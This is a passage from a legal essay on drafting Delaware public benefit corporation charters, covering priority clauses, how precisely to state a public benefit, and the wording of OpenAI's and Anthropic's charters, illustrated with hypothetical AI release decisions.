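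In *Jones Apparel*, Strine suggested that a statute may refer to the certificate only to make clear that a company cannot change the rule in its bylaws, which are easier to amend. That explanation fits section 365(c) but not section 366(c), which allows the reporting terms to appear in either the certificate or the bylaws. Even so, a list of optional reporting terms is weak evidence that the legislature meant to forbid a ranking.

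Fiduciary law raises a further objection. Alexander concludes that an ordinary Delaware company probably could not use section 102(b)(1) to make its directors serve people other than stockholders. When the legislature has wanted to let companies loosen fiduciary duties, it has usually passed a specific provision, which would have been unnecessary if section 102(b)(1) already allowed such changes. For example, section 102(b)(7) lets a company shield its directors from damages for carelessness, and section 122(17) lets it give up its claim to business opportunities that its directors might take for themselves.

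The objection is weaker for a PBC. Its stockholders have already accepted directors who do not work for them alone, so giving one benefit priority changes less. Alexander also worried that an ordinary company could use its charter to avoid the two-thirds vote and the buyout rights that then applied when a company became a PBC. The legislature has since removed both from the PBC sections. But it replaced the ordinary duty with a specific new one, and it can still be questioned whether a company has the authority to replace that duty too.

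Finally, Alexander thinks the word "balance" probably requires directors to give at least some weight to each interest, though this may rarely matter because the test in section 365(b) is lenient. Alexander also describes the statute as raising other people's interests to a level of importance "equal to that of stockholders", which fits poorly with permanently ranking one interest above the others. Cook reasoned in *Drakes Landing* that a PBC's directors cannot pursue price alone because they must balance, so presumably they cannot pursue the mission alone either.

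### Ranking an interest and excluding it

These arguments apply differently to different priority clauses. Suppose the clothing maker's charter requires directors to consider all three interests when they buy dye, and to put the rivers first when the interests conflict. The board still has to look at the price, so the stockholders' money affects the decision even though it cannot outweigh the rivers. The board can choose the cheaper of two equally clean dyes, bargain with suppliers, and turn down an expensive dye that would make no measurable difference to the water.

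If the charter instead required directors to consider *only* the rivers, they would have no reason to prefer the cheaper dye. Stockholders' interests would carry no weight, and it would be difficult to call this balancing.

The number of decisions a clause covers also matters. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance when it manages "the business and affairs" of the company, which suggests looking at its management as a whole. If the clause applies only to dye, directors still balance when they set wages, open shops or pay dividends. If it covered every decision, they would have none left in which to balance. But section 365(b) refers to a single "decision implicating the balance requirement", so a court might look for a balance in each decision.

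OpenAI's clause is harder to defend because it excludes the stockholders' financial interests from the decisions it covers. Its best defence is that it covers only some of the board's decisions. A founder who doesn't need to exclude an interest would do better to rank it below the named public benefit.

Whether the clause is valid matters less when directors want to follow it. If the clothing maker's board studies the cost and buys the cleaner dye, section 365(b) protects the decision even if the clause is invalid. Directors who refuse to look at the cost take a greater risk, because a stockholder could claim that they were uninformed or never balanced.

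The clause matters most when directors want to ignore it, but section 365(b) could then work against the founders, because an informed and disinterested decision to buy the cheap dye would normally satisfy the directors' fiduciary duties. *Jones Apparel* offers a way around this. The only claim before the court was that Maxwell's directors had broken the charter. Strine did not find that they had been careless or disloyal, but the breach was enough to defeat their choice of record date. The clothing maker should therefore write its clause as a limit on the board's power as well as a duty. A stockholder could then argue that the board had no authority to buy the cheap dye, however carefully it had decided.

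### What the attorneys general accepted

In May 2025, before OpenAI's restructuring later that year, a group of its critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to insist on a priority clause. Their letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), asked that the new PBC's certificate make the mission its directors' primary fiduciary duty. The signatories included Michael Dorff of the UCLA School of Law, who has written a book on PBCs. The letter cites section 102(b)(1) as authority and quotes its limit, but does not argue that a priority clause falls within that limit. The signatories also observed that no reported case had enforced a PBC's mission.

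That October, California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the safety clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's company law. Delaware's attorney general also let the restructuring go ahead.

The agreement is some evidence that the clause is defensible, because OpenAI's lawyers had to vouch for it and a regulator with good reason to want a working safeguard accepted it. But the statement about section 141(a) is one of OpenAI's representations. The attorney general relied on those representations and did not offer a separate legal opinion. The memorandum also provides that it does not determine the parties' rights in any other litigation, and the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights".

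An attorney general's consent also cannot bind the Delaware courts. Both attorneys general were protecting the assets and mission of a charity, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, so they had little reason to argue that the clause went too far. Investors do have a motive to argue this, and one with enough stock to sue could still ask the Court of Chancery to strike the clause down.

### What remains if a court strikes the clause down

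The company would still be a PBC with the benefit named in its certificate, but its directors would go back to balancing the three interests. The clothing maker's board could therefore continue to buy the cleaner dye but would no longer have to.

The charter should keep its other provisions in force if the priority clause is held invalid. Alexander's sample charter includes a severability provision, under which the invalidity of one part of an article does not affect the rest. Founders can also add a fallback that requires directors, if the priority clause fails, to give the named benefit the greatest weight the law allows. A court that rejected an absolute ranking might accept this fallback because it leaves every interest with some weight.

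The rest of the sample was not written for charters that rank the three interests. One sentence restates the directors' duty to balance them. If the clothing maker copied that sentence and added a priority clause, its charter would contain two conflicting instructions. The statute imposes the duty anyway, so the company can omit the sentence or state that the priority clause governs how directors carry out the duty.

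A flat rule is safer than a ranking when founders know exactly what they want to prevent. The clothing maker's charter could forbid it to buy dyes containing certain chemicals. Strine treated comparable limits, such as a ban on lending money to officers, as a normal use of a charter. Section 102(d) lets a charter term depend on outside facts, including a decision by another body, if the charter clearly explains how they apply, so the ban could follow a list kept by an environmental agency. Directors would still balance the three interests when choosing among the permitted dyes. Because a flat rule cannot deal with a danger that nobody foresaw, it would work better as a supplement to a priority clause than as a substitute for one.

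Control over the board also remains if the clause is lost. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. But Not For Private Gain points out that replacement directors would owe the same duty to balance and might feel bound to make the same choice. The nonprofit's safety committee is a stronger backstop. It has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, and its members act for the nonprofit when they use that right, so they do not have to balance the mission against investors' returns.

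Founders who find this too uncertain can form a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) instead. Alexander notes that Delaware's LLC statute expressly allows an operating agreement to modify managers' fiduciary duties. OpenAI's business was an LLC before the restructuring, and its operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI gave up that legal certainty when it moved to what it called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

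## Writing the benefit: how specific the named purpose should be

A priority clause changes little, however firmly it is worded, if the named benefit is so broad that almost any decision serves it. The statement of benefit has to meet the statutory definition, show directors what counts as success, and give a court a standard to apply if directors ignore the benefit.

Delaware's definition of a public benefit is easy to satisfy. The Delaware Code (2021) lists examples ranging from artistic and religious effects to economic and technological ones. The Delaware lawyers Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) point out in *Certificate of Incorporation (DE)* that the statute does not specify how much detail a company must give.

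Directors and courts need a more specific purpose than the definition requires. The clothing maker's benefit, "reducing river pollution from textile dyes", is clear enough to decide between two dyes. But suppose the cleaner dye halves the pollution from each shirt, and sales then rise from two million shirts a year to six million. The company's total pollution would rise by half. The directors could argue that the new customers would otherwise have bought dirtier shirts from a rival, so the rivers are cleaner overall. The wording could refer to pollution per shirt, the company's total pollution, or pollution in the rivers overall. If the founders wrote "reducing the total amount of dye that the Company and its suppliers release into rivers", growth by itself would no longer count as progress.

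### What companies have written

Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, examined the charters of 14 Delaware PBCs: the four then publicly traded and the ten largest that had raised venture capital. They thought only one of the 14 purpose statements could be measured objectively. They found most of the others too "vague and aspirational" to matter legally, or even to show whether a company was keeping to its mission.

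The insurer Lemonade, for example, aims to be "the world's most loved insurance company". Fisch and Solomon ask whose love counts, and whether Lemonade should earn it by being good at insurance or by giving to charity. In its 2019 financial year, the company donated $631,000, about 1% of its revenue, but nobody could tell from the stated purpose whether that was enough.

The software company Veeva names two benefits: providing products "intended to help make the industries we serve more productive" and creating "high-quality employment opportunities" in the communities where it operates. Economists measure productivity and anyone can compare wages, so Fisch and Solomon are a little harsh in calling these goals impossible to measure. The bigger problem is that most successful business software companies do both anyway. Customers buy their products to save time, and the companies hire people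 as they grow, so giving these benefits priority would change very few decisions. The word "intended" weakens the commitment further, because a product that made customers less productive would still qualify if Veeva had meant it to help.

Kickstarter's stated commitments include helping to bring creative projects to life, supporting "a more creative and equitable world" and fighting inequality. Its practice of giving 5% of its profits to charity is easy to check. But when its staff tried to form a union, which they approved by 46 votes to 37, the company opposed them and allegedly dismissed two workers for organising. People who think unions reduce inequality could accuse Kickstarter of breaking its commitment. Its managers could reply that the commitment was about society at large, and the wording is too broad to settle the argument.

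Ripple Foods, which makes a milk alternative, adopted the general benefit from B Lab's model and promised to assess its impact against a third-party standard. The outside standard is an advantage because the company does not judge itself by its own criteria. But Fisch and Solomon observe that directors still would not know whether they could use less environmentally friendly packaging to make the product safer.

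MPower, the student lender in *Drakes Landing*, has a measurable benefit, "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds". A court could count the loans and check the borrowers' family incomes, although the statement sets no minimum number of loans and does not define a low income. This precision made no difference in the 2026 case because the stockholders based their claim on the price, and a precise benefit affects a case only when someone with the right to sue relies on it.

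Fisch and Solomon acknowledge that their sample is small and perhaps unrepresentative. It also covers companies with substantial outside investment, whose founders may have kept the wording loose to reassure investors. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo give examples of varying quality from other Delaware PBCs. One company promises to increase sustainability "by fostering and facilitating the reuse of durable goods", which gives directors a goal and a way to reach it. Another promises to benefit community development in developing countries, which could cover almost anything it does there.

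### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic has changed its stated benefit once. In the certificates that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the 2021 version committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions keep the first phrase but replace the second with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, describes the benefit in nearly the same words as the later versions.

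The newer aim is slightly better for safety. Under the 2021 wording, technological improvement was one of the goals, so building a more capable model arguably achieved part of the benefit by itself. "Improvement" was also an awkward word for preventing a disaster, because prevention leaves people no better off than before. "Benefit" covers prevention more naturally, especially since Delaware's definition includes reducing negative effects.

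The commitment to safety depends mostly on the word *responsibly*. The statement does not name anyone to judge what is responsible, so the directors decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally has the power to elect most of them. The directors could compare a planned release with the company's own safety policy, with rivals' practice or with an outside standard, and might get a different answer from each. Rivals' practice is the weakest guide, because the standard falls if every company cuts its testing. Since Delaware already requires every PBC to operate responsibly, a court might decide that the word adds nothing.

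The phrase *long term* has no fixed period. It gives directors a good reason to turn down a profitable but dangerous product, but it also lets them accept harm now in return for gains that nobody can check for decades. A board could release a risky model early because it expected faster medical research to save more lives by 2050, and a critic could not prove it wrong.

The words "develop and maintain" cause the most difficulty because they make building AI part of the benefit. A clothing maker with a similar purpose would promise to "responsibly make shirts for the good of rivers". Its directors could switch to a cleaner dye, but they would struggle to justify making fewer shirts. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can delay or withhold a model, since acting responsibly may require it. But it would be harder for them to argue that leaving advanced AI to a safer competitor promotes the company's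 benefit.

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders also believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it leads in technical development and commercialisation. The argument is reasonable, since a company with few customers would have less money for safety research and less influence over its rivals. But if directors accept it, nearly any growth serves the named benefit, and they could approve most expansion plans in good faith even if Anthropic's charter ranked that benefit first. The ranking would matter when directors agreed that a lucrative product was irresponsible, but it would have little effect when they disagreed about that, which is probably more common.

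### OpenAI's wording

The certificate of OpenAI's PBC adopts its nonprofit parent's mission as its public benefit, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not part of that mission. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter that critics of the restructuring published in April, stresses this and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity". OpenAI's directors could therefore cite their stated benefit as a reason to stop building AGI, which Anthropic's directors could do less easily. In the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles separate from the company's certificate, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its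 values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. But as Not For Private Gain points out, this commitment would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally, and it is not.

The word *ensure* commits the company to a result that no company can guarantee. A court would presumably ask whether the directors had tried to achieve it, and they could try in many ways. In a March 2025 policy submission, OpenAI said it was building AI to help people solve hard problems because that could benefit the most people. Not For Private Gain objects that, on this reading, the mission would not distinguish OpenAI from a conventional AI company. Growth can therefore serve OpenAI's named benefit too, but only if the directors interpret the words that way.

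OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read strictly, a mission about AGI does not cover a harmful chatbot that falls short of that level. A reading that includes current models as steps towards AGI makes more sense, but the directors would have to choose it.

"All of humanity" is a stricter standard than Anthropic's "humanity" because it suggests that the gains should reach everyone. If the directors took it literally, a technology that made most people richer but put some out of work would not meet the standard. Almost any useful technology would meet it if they considered only the total gain.

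OpenAI's mission does not mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traces the wording through the nonprofit's tax filings. In 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the PBC's mentions it.

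The change in the tax filings matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit's articles already used the shorter wording before the restructuring, as the April 2025 letter shows, and the PBC's charter has a separate clause on safety and security. But that clause tells directors to consider only the mission, so Ebrahim still has a point. A director could argue that releasing a risky model early would benefit humanity more than holding it back, and the word "safely" would have made that argument harder. The loss of the phrase about financial return also matters for founders who want a ranking, because that phrase came closer to one than anything else in the mission.

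*OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposed that the PBC's charter explain what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Such detail would help people judge OpenAI's progress. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC must publish a report at least once a year to demonstrate progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain (September 2026) listed eight topics for the first report. Nearly all concern oversight, such as the safety committee's staff and directors' conflicts of interest. The list does not include a measure of whether AI is benefiting humanity, perhaps because the mission does not indicate what to measure.

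### Precision and how long it lasts

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise founders to name a purpose narrower than the general benefit, but broad enough that the company will rarely need to amend its certificate. Their example is a company that provides nutritious meals to schoolchildren. The certificate should name that purpose and leave out the company's current method. The company could then switch from cooking in school kitchens to delivering boxed lunches without seeking approval for new wording.

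Fisch and Solomon recommend a discrete primary purpose, such as minimising pollution or serving an identified group, stated in terms that outsiders can measure. They worry that a vague purpose would let new managers or controlling shareholders replace one set of social goals with another without changing the charter. A controlling shareholder could also use the vagueness for private gain.

The two recommendations are mostly compatible, because Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo warn against committing the company to a method, while Fisch and Solomon want it to commit to a goal. The school meals company could promise meals that meet a published nutrition standard and still change how it prepares them.

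Fisch and Solomon add that a company with several goals should say which ones it will prioritise. For example, one Delaware PBC in Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's notes includes improving access to donated breast milk and increasing breastfeeding rates among its benefits. Both are fairly easy to measure, but if better access to donated milk led some mothers to stop breastfeeding, the directors would not know which goal came first.

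Precise wording is riskier for an AI company because the dangers and the tests for them change quickly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain found 17 months later that the framework still did not reflect the company's new structure. OpenAI had also classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before adding safeguards for that level to the framework. Managers can revise a policy like this far more easily than a company can amend its certificate, so detailed tests in the certificate would probably become outdated even sooner.

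But a company may call a commitment outdated when it has merely become inconvenient. In its earliest tax filings, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities", but it had removed this by the 2020 filing. Openness may have come to seem dangerous as AI improved, or it may have become commercially costly. Either way, readers can see that the company dropped it. If OpenAI had promised only to benefit humanity, it could have stopped sharing its plans without changing its stated purpose.

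### One AI benefit in three versions

Suppose an AI company has finished a new model. Its safety staff want three more months to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting would cost $1 billion in sales and let a rival release first. The company's charter puts its named benefit ahead of profit in release decisions, and the table shows three ways to write that benefit.

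| Version | Wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | To develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity | Directors must have some public reason for their choice |
| Intermediate | To reduce the risk that advanced AI, whoever builds it, causes mass loss of life or escapes human control | Directors must choose the option that they believe carries less of this risk |
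| Precise | To prevent AI from helping anyone make weapons capable of killing more than 1,000 people, by releasing no model until an independent evaluator publishes a finding that it gives no substantial help with them | The company cannot release the model before the finding |

Under the broad version, the directors could wait because testing is responsible, or release now because the revenue would pay for safety research. A court would probably accept either decision.

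Under the intermediate version, the $1 billion matters only if the directors can explain how earning it would reduce the risk. They might still release the model, for example, because customers would otherwise use a rival's more dangerous one. But they would need evidence that the rival's model was more dangerous, and a court could ask whether they had looked for any. This version also leaves them free to stop building AI, because building it is the company's business and not its named benefit.

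Under the precise version, the directors' opinion of the rival is irrelevant, and a court only has to check whether the evaluator has published the finding. However, if the model passed the weapons test but could shut down a power grid, the directors could release it without breaching the statement. The company might also choose a friendly evaluator. To guard against this, the founders could borrow the conditions that Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's sample certificate sets for the organisation behind the reporting standard. That organisation must be outside the company's control and must disclose its owners, its sources of funding and how it selects its governing body. The founders should also say who chooses a replacement if the evaluator closes.

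Delaware lets a PBC name more than one benefit, so the founders could use both the intermediate and the precise versions. The intermediate version would cover dangers nobody had listed, and the precise one would give a court a simple rule for the danger they feared most. The founders should also state that passing the weapons test does not by itself satisfy the broader benefit. Otherwise, directors could treat a pass as permission to ignore every other risk.

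## Writing the priority clause, and what each form does to a decision

Founders can write a priority clause in at least five ways. These sound alike but lead to different results when a lot of money is at stake, and a simple argument about funding can reverse most of those results.

### A hypothetical release decision

Suppose an AI company's named benefit is "to reduce the risk that advanced AI, whoever builds it, seriously harms the public". The company has finished a new model, and its directors must decide whether to release it now or after three months of safety tests. Releasing it now would earn $300 million more than waiting. The directors estimate that releasing it now has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm to people outside the company, and that the tests would cut that chance to 0.2%.

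A common way to compare a possible harm with a certain gain is to multiply the harm by its probability. The expected harm is $200 million if the company releases the model now and $40 million if it waits, so waiting would save the public an expected $160 million and cost the company $300 million. Directors who cared about the public as much as shareholders would therefore release the model now. Directors would wait only if they thought a dollar of public harm mattered more than about $1.88 of profit.

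Founders who want the company to wait therefore need a clause that gives the public's safety more weight than the shareholders' money, even if the directors are fair-minded.

### What directors can do without a clause

Under a duty to consider, the directors must look at the 1% risk as well as the $300 million, and can then choose either option. They must also look at the other groups and interests on the list. Murray counts 13 within the seven items in B Lab's model legislation.

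Under Delaware's duty to balance, the directors should give the risk some weight, but two members of the drafting committee whom Murray interviewed disagreed about how much this adds to a duty to consider it. Frederick Alexander thought that "balance" differed little from "consider", because directors could balance the interests and still give one of them negligible weight. Samuel Nolen thought that "balance" set a higher hurdle. On either view, the directors could release the model now, wait for the tests, or sell it at first only to customers they had vetted, just as they could under a duty to consider.

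### Five ways to write the clause

The mildest form states an intention, as the model legislation invites companies to do:

> The Company intends to give the Public Benefit priority over the shareholders' financial interests.

The board must wait only if a court treats the stated intention as binding rather than as permission. Adding that the directors "shall" act on the intention removes the doubt.

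A strict ranking gives a direct order:

> When the Public Benefit conflicts with the shareholders' financial interests, the directors shall choose the option they reasonably believe better serves the Public Benefit.

The board must wait, even if an early release would earn $3 billion. Suppose that, after these tests, another three months of testing would cost a further $300 million and cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.19%. The clause would still require the board to wait, though the expected saving to the public would be only $2 million. If there were always one more test to run, the company might never release anything. Founders can avoid this by requiring the directors to choose the option that serves the benefit *materially* better, or by setting a threshold, such as a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a disaster. With that threshold, the board would still have to wait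 for the first round of tests, which easily meets it, but not for the second.

The third form limits what directors may think about when they decide certain subjects:

> In deciding whether and when to release a model, the directors shall consider only the Public Benefit.

OpenAI's clause takes this form for decisions about safety and security. Here, too, the board must wait. The rule differs from a strict ranking when two options are equally safe. Suppose a second laboratory could run the same tests just as well in two months, which would save the company $100 million. A strict ranking would let the board choose that laboratory for the saving, but this rule would not let it consider the saving.

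The list of subjects also leaves gaps. The board could cut the testing budget or let customers connect the model to more powerful tools, and either decision might raise the risk without being about release. Founders can close most of these gaps by covering "any decision that could materially change the risk", but directors would then have to judge which decisions qualify.

A fourth form ranks the benefit first but yields when the company's survival is at stake:

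> The directors shall give the Public Benefit priority over the shareholders' financial interests, unless doing so would leave the Company unable to pay its debts when they fall due.

A company with $2 billion in the bank must wait, but one with $100 million and a $250 million loan due next month may release the model. The exception is sensible because a bankrupt company cannot do safety research and might have to sell its models to a buyer with no such clause. But the public faces the same 1% risk in both cases, and the directors could create the emergency by borrowing too much.

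Founders can narrow the exception by requiring that an independent accountant confirm the shortage and that the directors first try other sources of money. Even a struggling company may find such sources, as the student lender MPower did, though they can be costly for existing stockholders.

The weakest form is a tie-breaker:

> If the directors have weighed all the interests and find two options equally good, they shall choose the one that serves the Public Benefit better.

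On a simple count, releasing the model now comes out $140 million ahead, so there is no tie and the board can release it. The board would have to wait if an early release earned exactly $160 million, but real estimates are almost never equal.

A company could strengthen the tie-breaker by giving public harm a fixed weight. If each dollar of expected public harm counted as two dollars of profit, waiting would be worth $320 million and the board would have to wait. However, the result would depend on the directors' own estimates. If they estimated the risk of an early release at 0.9% instead of 1%, which would be hard to prove wrong, waiting would be worth only $280 million and they could release the model.

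### When profit becomes a means to the mission

Now suppose the chief executive proposes to spend the whole $300 million on safety research. The research would cut the chance of a different $20 billion disaster, caused by any company's AI, from 2% to 1%. That would save the public an expected $200 million, compared with $160 million from waiting for the tests. Since the named benefit covers AI "whoever builds it", releasing the model without waiting appears to serve the benefit better.

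The table shows what each instruction requires before and after the directors accept this argument.

| Instruction | On the original figures | If the money would fund the research |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consider | May release or wait | May release or wait |
| Duty to balance | May release or wait | May release or wait |
| Stated intention, if binding | Must wait | Must release |
| Strict ranking | Must wait | Must release |
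| Only the benefit, on listed subjects | Must wait | Must release |
| Ranking with a solvency exception | Must wait unless it could not pay its debts | Must release |
| Tie-breaker | May release or wait | May release or wait |

Directors can use this argument to get around a strict ranking without breaking it. The ranking puts the benefit above profit, but they are no longer choosing profit for its own sake. The rule that they may consider only the benefit does not stop them either, because they consider money only as a way to reduce risk.

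The argument is sometimes right, since safety research is expensive. But directors can use it to defend almost any profitable decision. The risk from an early release is also immediate, while the research might fail or never happen.

A board that takes the argument seriously should check how much of the money would go to safety. If smaller sums were equally effective per dollar, the company would have to spend $240 million of the $300 million to match the benefit of waiting. If it spent 10%, or $30 million, the research would save the public only $20 million. The board should also ask whether the company could pay for the research another way. If it could, the research is not a reason to release the model early.

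### Wordings that limit the argument

The most direct solution is to stop directors from counting money as part of the benefit:

> In applying this clause, the directors shall not count revenue, profit or market share, or anything the Company might do with them, as serving the Public Benefit.

With this sentence added, a strict ranking again requires the board to wait. But the sentence excludes the argument even when it is true. In the example, the public would lose an expected $40 million of protection. Founders may reasonably accept that loss, since the people estimating the value of the research will often be the people who want to release the model.

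A less strict version would let directors count the research if the company had already set the money aside for a named project, outside its control, and an independent reviewer had found that the project would probably prevent more harm than delaying the release would. The chief executive would have to commit the money before the release, which would show whether the company meant to spend it on safety.

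Founders could also narrow the named benefit to reducing harm from the company's own models. Research that made rivals' models safer would then no longer justify an early release, but safety research on the company's future models still might. The narrower wording would give directors less reason to help make other companies' AI safer.

None of these changes addresses the claim that customers will use a rival's more dangerous model if the company waits, because that claim does not depend on how the company uses its profits. Founders who distrust the claim can write the clause to require specific evidence for it.

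A company that wanted a firm but workable rule for releases could combine several of these parts:

> When deciding whether and when to release a model, the directors shall consider both the Public Benefit and the shareholders' financial interests. If the two conflict, the directors shall choose the option they reasonably believe serves the Public Benefit materially better. They shall not count revenue, profit or market share, or anything the Company might do with them, as serving the Public Benefit. The directors may depart from this ranking only if an independent accountant confirms that the Company could not otherwise pay its debts when they fall due, and only as far as necessary to pay them.

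### Why some scholars want a ranking

The main academic argument for ranking is that directors with many equal duties have no real guidance. Callison, in *Benefit Corporations, Innovation, and Statutory Design*, imagines a company that puts its headquarters in a small Colorado town so that staff can walk or cycle to work, and spends 10% of its profits on technology education in the town's schools. Under B Lab's model, its directors would also have to consider the global environment and every community where a supplier has offices, which might complicate even an order for toilet paper. Like Thorelli, Callison expects such directors to "follow the money" and side with shareholders.

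According to Callison, Loewenstein (2013) concludes in *Benefit Corporations: A Challenge in Corporate Governance* that the long list gives directors an impossible task and will make their decisions worse. Thorelli explains that people who face too many options tend to keep choosing the same one or two, or to put the decision off. A board might therefore attend to shareholders and customers every time and neglect the rest, or delay until an opportunity has passed.

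The argument is persuasive for the long list in B Lab's model but weaker for the release decision, where the directors compare only two main interests and know roughly how large each one is. They could decide without a ranking, but they cannot learn from the law which answer the founders wanted.

Murray (2012) argues in *Choose Your Own Master* that a company should choose the master its directors serve. In a passage that Thorelli quotes, Murray warns that managers can hide "subtle selfishness" more easily when a company does not have to make its priorities clear. If the AI company's charter does not rank its priorities, a director who wants a larger bonus can defend an early release as good for customers, staff or national prosperity. A ranking that puts public safety first rules out most of those defences.

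In the 2014 article, Murray adds that Delaware's law would have been clearer if it had made the specific benefit a PBC's top priority. Murray reads New York's law as ranking the general benefit above a company's other purposes, but this does little to help directors because the general benefit is vague and probably includes benefits to shareholders.

Murray also argues that a ranking can be useful even if courts rarely enforce it. William Allen, a former head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, observed that most people like to think they live up to what society expects. A director who has agreed to put safety first may therefore feel bound to do so even without the threat of a lawsuit. This is plausible for directors who are unsure what to do, but less so for those who would lose a lot of money by waiting.

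Other scholars want different remedies. In *Strange Creatures*, Lacovara (2011) argues that directors of benefit corporations already owe a "duty of obedience" to the company's benefit purposes, much as nonprofit directors owe one to their organization's mission. If courts agreed, the named benefit would carry more weight even without a priority clause. In *To "B" or not to "B"*, Burba would leave directors free to weigh the interests but give some outsiders a right to sue. That would put more pressure on directors, but a judge would still need a standard for deciding whether they had chosen wrongly.

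### Thorelli's draft statute

Thorelli would require every benefit corporation to name a specific benefit. Directors would have to consider both the company's ability to "pursue or create" that benefit and the shareholders' financial interests, but they "shall give priority only to" the company's ability to pursue the benefit. They could also choose to consider employees, customers, the community, the environment and the company's own interests.

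A company could make this wider list mandatory in its articles, but it would then have to call itself a general public benefit corporation. Thorelli makes companies opt in because people tend to leave defaults alone, so companies might otherwise take on the wider list without choosing it. Even in a company that opted in, the specific benefit would decide the outcome.

Thorelli illustrates the draft with a gym whose specific benefit is to help Americans become healthy through exercise and to raise awareness of fitness. Its directors are thinking about putting up bright electronic advertisements in a neighbourhood beside a marsh, where residents have no park or exercise facilities nearby. They may consider damage to the marsh, neighbours' dislike of the lights, and the effects on staff, customers and shareholders. They then base the final decision on what best promotes fitness, which seems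 to favour the advertisements.

The example shows how a ranking simplifies a decision with many competing interests, but it leaves out the conflict that most concerns founders, between the mission and the shareholders. The advertisements would promote fitness and bring the gym more customers, so both would benefit, while the marsh and the neighbours would lose. A harder test would be a poor neighbourhood where advertisements would persuade many people to exercise but few could afford to join the gym. Under Thorelli's draft, advertising there would still take priority, even at a loss.

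The draft's wording is also weak because it gives priority to the company's *ability to pursue* the benefit, and money increases that ability. In the release decision, the directors could argue that an extra $300 million would leave the company better able to reduce the risks of AI, even if they had no plan for spending it. If the clause gave priority to the benefit itself, they would at least have to explain how the money would reduce those risks.

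Callison's criticisms support Thorelli's diagnosis but not a compulsory ranking. Callison objects to legislatures and B Lab deciding what good a company should do, and prefers a Colorado proposal that would have let shareholders choose a general benefit, specific benefits or both. On that view, a company should be free to choose whether to rank its benefit first. An optional ranking seems better for a statute, because a compulsory one would exclude founders who want to treat several interests as equals. Founders who do want a ranking would then have to write it well themselves.

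### Objections to ranking

One objection is that a ranking makes a company less flexible. Thorelli acknowledges that directors with a narrow duty might obey its letter and ignore its spirit, while a general duty leaves them free to find new ways of doing good. Thorelli replies that companies with vague duties must wait for courts to explain them, at great expense, and may face frivolous lawsuits in the meantime. Chang (2024), in *Substance Over Symbolism*, also criticises benefit corporation laws for giving directors "nebulous duties" that make directors more likely to be held liable.

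Founders can answer the objection by limiting the clause to the decisions they worry about most. The AI company could rank safety first in release decisions and leave its directors free to balance interests when they set salaries or open an office. The threat of lawsuits is a weak answer, because few people can sue and courts have decided few cases.

Another objection is that a ranking will deter investors. In the release decision, an investor who owned 10% of the company would give up about $30 million for the public's safety. Thorelli replies that socially responsible investors already manage about $6.2 trillion, nearly a tenth of all professionally managed money in the United States, and that Patagonia doubled in size and tripled its profits in the years after 2008.

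This evidence doesn't show that investors would accept a ranking. Thorelli notes that many socially responsible investors still care most about their returns, and Patagonia did not become a benefit corporation until 2012. Brakman Reiser (2011) gives the case for ranking more support, arguing that benefit corporations will struggle to attract new sources of money if nobody can enforce their social mission. Investors who care about the mission might be more willing to buy shares if a clear clause protected it.

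Callison also quotes the judge Frank Easterbrook and the law professor Daniel Fischel, who argue that a newspaper company that puts publishing before profit treats its investors fairly, because the original investors agreed to that priority and later investors paid a share price that reflected it. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that adopts its clause before it sells shares. It does not show that the company could raise enough money, and it does not apply to a company that adds the clause later, over the objections of investors who had expected profit to come first.

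The most serious objection is that a priority clause could harm people and interests outside the ranking. Murray quotes B Lab's co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert, who gives the example of a company that donates all its profits to charity but dumps toxins in the river behind its factory. A clause that put the charity first could encourage directors to accept the pollution. Thorelli replies that a vague general duty can make such behaviour even easier to hide, and that companies can opt in to considering the wider list. But even in a company that opts in, directors only have to consider the pollution before putting the charity first.

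Careful drafting can answer more of this objection. Thorelli's draft ranks the specific benefit above every other interest, while the combined clause ranks it only above the shareholders' financial interests. Suppose hospitals could use the new AI model to diagnose patients sooner, and patients would die because of a three-month delay. Under Thorelli's draft, the directors would have to wait for the tests. Under the combined clause, they could not release the model early for the sake of the $300 million, but they could still weigh the patients' lives against the risk to the public.

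## OpenAI's clause and its first year

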